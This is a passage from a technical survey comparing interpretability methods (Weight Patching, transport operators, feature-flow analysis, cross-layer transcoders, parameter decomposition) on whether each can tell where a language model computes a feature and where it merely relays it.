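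Sun and colleagues' Weight Patching method needs two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version of it further trained to follow instructions. It copies one component's weights from the instruction-trained model into the base model, then runs the base model on an unchanged prompt. The proposition about interventions at one site doesn't apply here, because a weight patch replaces the component's mechanism with a different mechanism rather than with a constant, as an activation patch does.

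Following an instruction can affect hundreds of words, so a single logit is a poor measure of success. Sun and colleagues instead take the trained model's stream at one layer and position, and average the difference between prompts with and without the instruction. This gives a direction $v$. They choose the layer whose direction, when added to the base model's stream, best restores the behaviour. Let $F(M,x)$ be the similarity between $v$ and model $M$'s stream there on prompt $x$. The score of component $c$ is

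$$E_w(c)=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{c\leftarrow\text{trained}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{trained}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right],$$

where $M_{\text{base}}^{c\leftarrow\text{trained}}$ is the base model with the trained weights for $c$ only. The matching score for activation patching, $E_a(c)$, has the same form but copies the component's activation on the same prompt. A relay with identical weights in both models can score highly on $E_a$ if it passes on a new signal. On $E_w$ it always scores zero.

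In the main example, Llama-3.2-3B is told to answer in capital letters. Activation patching gave its highest scores mostly to attention heads in middle layers, while Weight Patching gave them mostly to MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the top heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered more. The critical heads attended to the instruction much more than the same heads in the base model did.

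From this, Sun and colleagues infer that early neurons are the source of the signal, middle-layer heads gather and route it, and neurons after the chosen layer turn it into output. To check the link between neurons and heads, they took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and traced which neurons supplied each one. The overlap with the neurons from Weight Patching averaged 0.507 for capital letters and 0.353 over six tasks. But both searches multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same score, so some overlap would appear anyway.

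They use gradients because exact patching is slow. Testing every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days of computing, compared with 28 seconds for the approximation

$$F(M_{\text{base}}^{c\leftarrow\text{trained}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)\approx\sum_{p\in c}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{\partial\theta_p},$$

where $\Delta\theta_p$ is the amount by which training changed weight $p$. The two methods shared 80% of their top 1,000 neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model, but only 49% in the largest one.

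Weight Patching doesn't compare heads and neurons quite evenly. It copies all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output matrices, because heads in some models share keys and values. If training changed a head mainly through its values, the head would score too low.

### A changed relay can look like a source

The weight score shows where two models differ, which may not be where the signal arises. In Network 1, MLP 1 computes whether both inputs are 1, and MLP 2 copies the result. Suppose this is the trained model, and any MLP that training changed wrote zero before training. The table gives the share of the logit that each patch restores on the input $(1,1)$.

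| What training changed | Weights of MLP 1 | Weights of MLP 2 | Activation of MLP 1 | Activation of MLP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 1, which computes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP 2, which copies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, Weight Patching succeeds where activation patching fails, because only the MLP that computes the feature receives a score. In the second row, it identifies the relay, because the base model could already compute the feature but didn't pass it on. In the third row, neither MLP receives a score by itself, and only copying both sets of weights would restore the answer.

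The second row could plausibly describe instruction following. The base model may already recognise a request for capital letters, and training may only have connected that signal to the layers that determine the output words. Sun and colleagues therefore define "source" relative to the pair of models and the size of the parts they swap, and call the early neurons candidate sources.

A neuron's gate and up weights determine when it responds, and its down weights determine the direction it writes to. Rankings based on the gate or up weights alone were much closer to the full ranking than those based on the down weights alone, so training seems to have changed mainly what the neurons respond to. This is evidence against the idea that they merely write an old signal in a new direction, but they could still be relays that have begun to read a signal they used to ignore.

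The results also depend on having a reliable direction $v$. Sun and colleagues found one for only six of the tasks in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and left out the rest.

### Predicting a later state from an earlier one

The test in *Activation Transport Operators* needs only one model. It takes its features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If a feature has direction $d_f$ at layer $\ell+k$, the question is whether the stream $k$ layers earlier, at the same token, already determines its strength. A linear map $T$ and a constant vector $b$ predict the later stream $h_{\ell+k}$ from the earlier one:

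$$\hat h_{\ell+k}=T\,h_\ell+b,\qquad a_{\text{true}}=d_f\cdot h_{\ell+k},\qquad a_{\text{pred}}=d_f\cdot\hat h_{\ell+k}.$$

The paper calls the feature "transported" if $a_{\text{pred}}$ closely matches $a_{\text{true}}$, and "synthesised" if not. It measures the match with $R^2$, the share of the variance in $a_{\text{true}}$ that the prediction explains.

On the small networks, this distinguishes computing $v$ from transmitting it. The stream just before MLP 2 contains $a$, $b$ and $u$. In Network 1, $v$ equals $u$, so a linear map predicts $v$ perfectly. In Network 2, $u$ is just a copy of $a$, and $v$ is 1 only when both $a$ and $b$ are 1. If all four inputs are equally likely, the best linear prediction of $v$ is $\tfrac12a+\tfrac12b-\tfrac14$, with an $R^2$ of $2/3$.

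That gap shrinks when the inputs usually agree. Suppose $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each make up 49% of the data and the other two inputs 1% each. The $R^2$ in Network 2 rises to 0.98, which looks like transport although MLP 2 still does the computing. The $R^2$ in Network 3 is also misleading. It is 1 because the output of MLP 2 always equals $u$, even though MLP 2 checks $b$ again. The map is fitted to predict a feature, and the inputs that predict it can differ from those the component uses.

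The experiments used about 250,000 tokens and Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google. Maps across one or four layers predicted many features at layer 10 with an $R^2$ above 0.95. Fewer features reached that level as the distance grew, and fewer did so in later layers even over short distances. At layer 21, the fit was worst for maps across ten layers and improved over longer distances, which the paper does not explain.

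These scores include only tokens on which the feature is active, so they measure how well the map predicts the feature's strength when it is present, not whether the map predicts that it will appear. A feature that an MLP switches on could still score well if its strength follows something in the earlier stream.

Replacing the residual stream with the map's prediction at five tokens per sequence tested whether the model could still predict the next token. The resulting loss in next-token prediction was under 1.2% of the loss from zeroing the stream when the map spanned fewer than five layers, and 7.1% when it spanned ten. This is good evidence that a linear map preserves most of the information later layers use, but the test covers the whole stream, so it can't show that the map preserved any particular feature.

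The paper also estimates how many dimensions of the stream carry linear transport. It finds pairs of earlier and later directions that are as strongly correlated as possible, with correlations $\rho_i$, and calculates

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\rho_i^4}.$$

Out of 2,304 dimensions, this formula gives 2,198 for adjacent layers and 1,291 for layers ten apart. It measures how evenly the correlation is spread, not how strong it is, so it would give the full 2,304 even if every $\rho_i$ were 0.1. The drop shows that the correlation is concentrated in fewer directions when layers are farther apart, but not how many features persist from one layer to the other.

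The paper acknowledges four limits. It studied only one model, and it didn't try using the maps to edit individual features. Its maps connect only states at the same token, so a word that an attention head merely copied from another position would look synthesised. It also counts a linear combination of earlier features as transport, and says this makes it underestimate synthesis. Whether this last point is a limit depends on how transmission is defined, since the usability definition also counts adding two features at one position as transmission.

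### Sorting features by the direction they occupy

A cheaper way to ask where a feature came from is to look for its direction in the layer's inputs and outputs. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, take a feature from the stream after a layer and compare it with the dictionaries of three other sparse autoencoders, trained on the stream before the layer, the MLP's output and the attention output. If $f$ is the feature's direction and $w_k^{(P)}$ are the directions in dictionary $P$, all of length 1, the score is the best match,

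$$s^{(P)}=\max_k\; f\cdot w^{(P)}_k.$$

The scores sort features into four groups, with thresholds that differ from layer to layer.

| Match in the earlier stream | Match in the MLP or attention output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | carried over unchanged |
| High | High | processed by that block |
| Low | High | newborn |
| Low | Low | unexplained |

The method needs only the dictionaries, not any text. Laptev and colleagues checked it against real activations in Gemma 2 2B by recording which of a feature's three best matches were active on the same token. The similarity scores differed between the resulting groups much as expected. In layers 0 to 5, many features had no active match. After layer 18, fewer features came from the MLP alone and more came from the earlier stream alone. Few features came from attention, but Laptev and colleagues warn that their own attention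 autoencoders may be partly responsible.

They also removed a matched feature and tested whether the later one disappeared. Removing the best match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five best. For matches in an MLP's output, this result confirms which block wrote the vector but doesn't show how that block produced it. The stream is a sum, so removing a vector from the MLP's output also removes it from the stream after the layer.

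A component can also write an existing feature to a new direction. In Network 1, MLP 2 copies $u$ into the direction of $v$, which no earlier component has written to. In Network 2, MLP 2 computes $v$ and writes it to the same direction. The analysis would label $v$ newborn in both networks. It would also label "Paris" newborn if the layer-20 MLP only moved an existing "Paris" feature to the direction that the unembedding reads.

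### Transcoders that write to many layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, handle relays differently, by building a replacement for the MLPs in which a chain of copies can become a single step. A transcoder is a wide network, with few units active at a time, that is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder has units, also called features, that read the stream at one layer and write to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

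$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,h^\ell\big),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $h^\ell$ is the stream that the transcoder reads at layer $\ell$, $\hat y^\ell$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven steps, all of them "Copenhagen" features. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed these into features at layer 1. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with single-layer ones.

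The training objective encourages a single feature to write to several layers. Besides reconstruction error, it penalises each active feature by $\tanh(c\,\|W\|\,a)$, where $a$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant and $\|W\|$ is the joint length of all its output vectors. Suppose seven MLPs in a row each write a vector of length 1 for "Copenhagen". Seven separate features incur a total penalty of $7\tanh(ca)$. One feature that writes all seven vectors has a joint length of $\sqrt7\approx2.65$, so its penalty is at most 38% as large, and it reconstructs the outputs equally well.

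But the replacement has a different causal structure from the original. Ablating the third MLP in the chain removes every later copy in the original model, whereas in the replacement the layer-1 feature still writes directly to the later layers. In the single-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, "Copenhagen" features also activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this, and Ameisen and colleagues say the graph is unfaithful to the extent that the original model works that way.

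The same freedom can move a computation to the wrong layer. In Network 2, MLP 2 checks whether both inputs are 1. A transcoder feature at layer 1 could respond when $a+b$ exceeds 1.5 and write $v$ directly into the reconstruction of MLP 2. This would reproduce every activation but place the computation one layer too early.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so that all activations in the transcoder model match the original's exactly. They then draw an attribution graph, in which the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times the connecting weight $w_{s\to t}$. Since matching activations don't guarantee matching mechanisms, they also perturbed features in the original model. The graph's predictions of how strongly one feature affects another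 had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

Fixing the attention patterns completely hides how the model chooses where to attend. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows the word being copied. The graph omits the step that selects this word, which is the step that computes "the answer is Sally".

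A feature's label can also obscure whether it computes a result or transmits one. When Haiku adds two numbers, one feature responds if they end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues had first judged from text examples that a feature of this kind represented sums ending in 5. A feature with that label could be passing on a finished result, whereas a feature for 6 and 9 combines the two inputs. They corrected the mistake by plotting the feature's response to all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, a check that few topics outside arithmetic allow.

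### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder can represent functions that the original network could not. Their alternative splits each of the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces,

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}+\Delta,$$

where each piece, or subcomponent, reads the direction $V_c$ and writes the direction $U_c$, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. Training looks for pieces of which few are needed on any one input. The model should also survive partial or complete removal of the unneeded ones in any combination, including combinations that an optimiser chooses to do the most damage.

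They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. To see how the pieces affect each other, they calculate

$$\mathrm{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'}.$$

Here $a_c=V_c^{\top}x$ is the activation of piece $c$, $x$ is the input to its matrix, and $g_{c'}$, a number between 0 and 1, estimates how necessary piece $c'$ is to the model on this input. The star means that the gradient cannot flow through any other piece, which removes indirect influence.

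For example, suppose $a_2=2a_1$ and $a_3=a_1+3a_2$, with $a_1=1$ and all three pieces needed. The ordinary gradient of $a_3$ with respect to $a_1$ is 7. Stopping the gradient at $a_2$ leaves 1, the direct influence. The other 6 appears on the edge from $a_2$ to $a_3$. So a piece that acts only through a relay has no direct edge to the output.

Such a graph shows what MLP 2 reads in the small networks on the input $(1,1)$. In Network 1, MLP 2 has an edge only from $u$, and in Network 2 it has edges of equal size from $u$ and $b$. These edges distinguish the networks but don't show what function MLP 2 computes, because an MLP that wrote $u+b$ would have the same two edges as one that checks whether both are 1. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs track influence without explaining how a part of the network turns its inputs into an output. Gradients can also understate the influence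 of attention when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token.

Their main example is "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Along one path, the layer-0 MLP responds to "princess" and writes a signal associated with women, and attention in layer 3 carries that signal to the position of "lost". The pieces that direct this attention are active on almost every token, so the model moves the signal through a general mechanism for reading the previous word. A second path responds to the verb and promotes object pronouns.

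Under the weights definition, the first MLP computes "female" and the attention transmits it. But the MLP might only re-encode "female" under the usability definition, because a linear reader may already be able to find it in the embedding of "princess".

Six pieces along these paths are enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895. But when an optimiser chose which of the supposedly unneeded pieces to remove, and by how much, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a larger graph of 150 pieces, it was 0.443 under the same kind of optimised removal. The six pieces leave out most of what the model does to reach the answer, including the parts that suppress other answers.

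This method can also cover the choice of where to attend, because it splits the query and key matrices too. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Layer 1 attention brings information about the opening bracket to the position of "v", where it helps form the query that layer 2 uses to find an opening bracket. Removing layer 2's attention output at that position lowers the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicts a closing bracket, but no longer the matching kind. Layer 1 transmits information that layer 2 uses partly to select what to fetch, much as Llama uses ordering IDs in the belief-tracking stories of Prakash and colleagues.

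The list of needed pieces is uncertain. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging removals, the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Removing some combinations of pieces that the method labels unneeded can therefore still change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness to such removals is desirable, since an optimiser can also exploit random interference between unused pieces, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

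### What each method counts as computing

The two small networks make the differences concrete. MLP 2 copies in Network 1 and computes in Network 2.

| Method | What counts as computing | MLP 2 in Network 1 | MLP 2 in Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Patching | changed weights bring back the signal | scores if training changed it | scores if training changed it |
| Transport operators | no linear map from the earlier stream predicts the feature | transported | synthesised, unless $a$ and $b$ nearly always agree |
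| Feature-flow analysis | a block writes a direction that the stream lacked | newborn | newborn |
| Cross-layer transcoder | a new sparse unit responds | may merge with MLP 1 | may move to layer 1 |
| Parameter decomposition | the weights used here turn inputs into the feature | reads $u$ | reads $u$ and $b$ |

Transport operators come closest to the usability definition, with a linear reader limited to one position. Weight Patching and parameter decomposition use the weights definition, but Weight Patching covers only weights that training changed. Feature-flow analysis fits neither definition, because it counts a rotated copy of a feature as a new feature. Cross-layer transcoders count a step wherever a thresholded sum of the stream helps reconstruct later outputs, but the original model may take that step elsewhere.

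The choice affects conclusions about real models. *Activation Transport Operators* and Laptev and colleagues both studied Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders from the same public collection, but reached nearly opposite views of its later layers. *Activation Transport Operators* found that linear maps predicted fewer features in those layers, and interprets this as a shift towards synthesis. Laptev and colleagues found that fewer new features appear in the later layers and that most come from the preceding layers.

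Both studies could be right, because a feature can keep its direction from one layer to the next while the later layer changes its strength nonlinearly. Matching directions would then count the feature as carried over, but a linear map would fail to predict its strength. The studies also selected their features differently, so we would need to run both tests on the same features to find out whether the definitions explain the disagreement.
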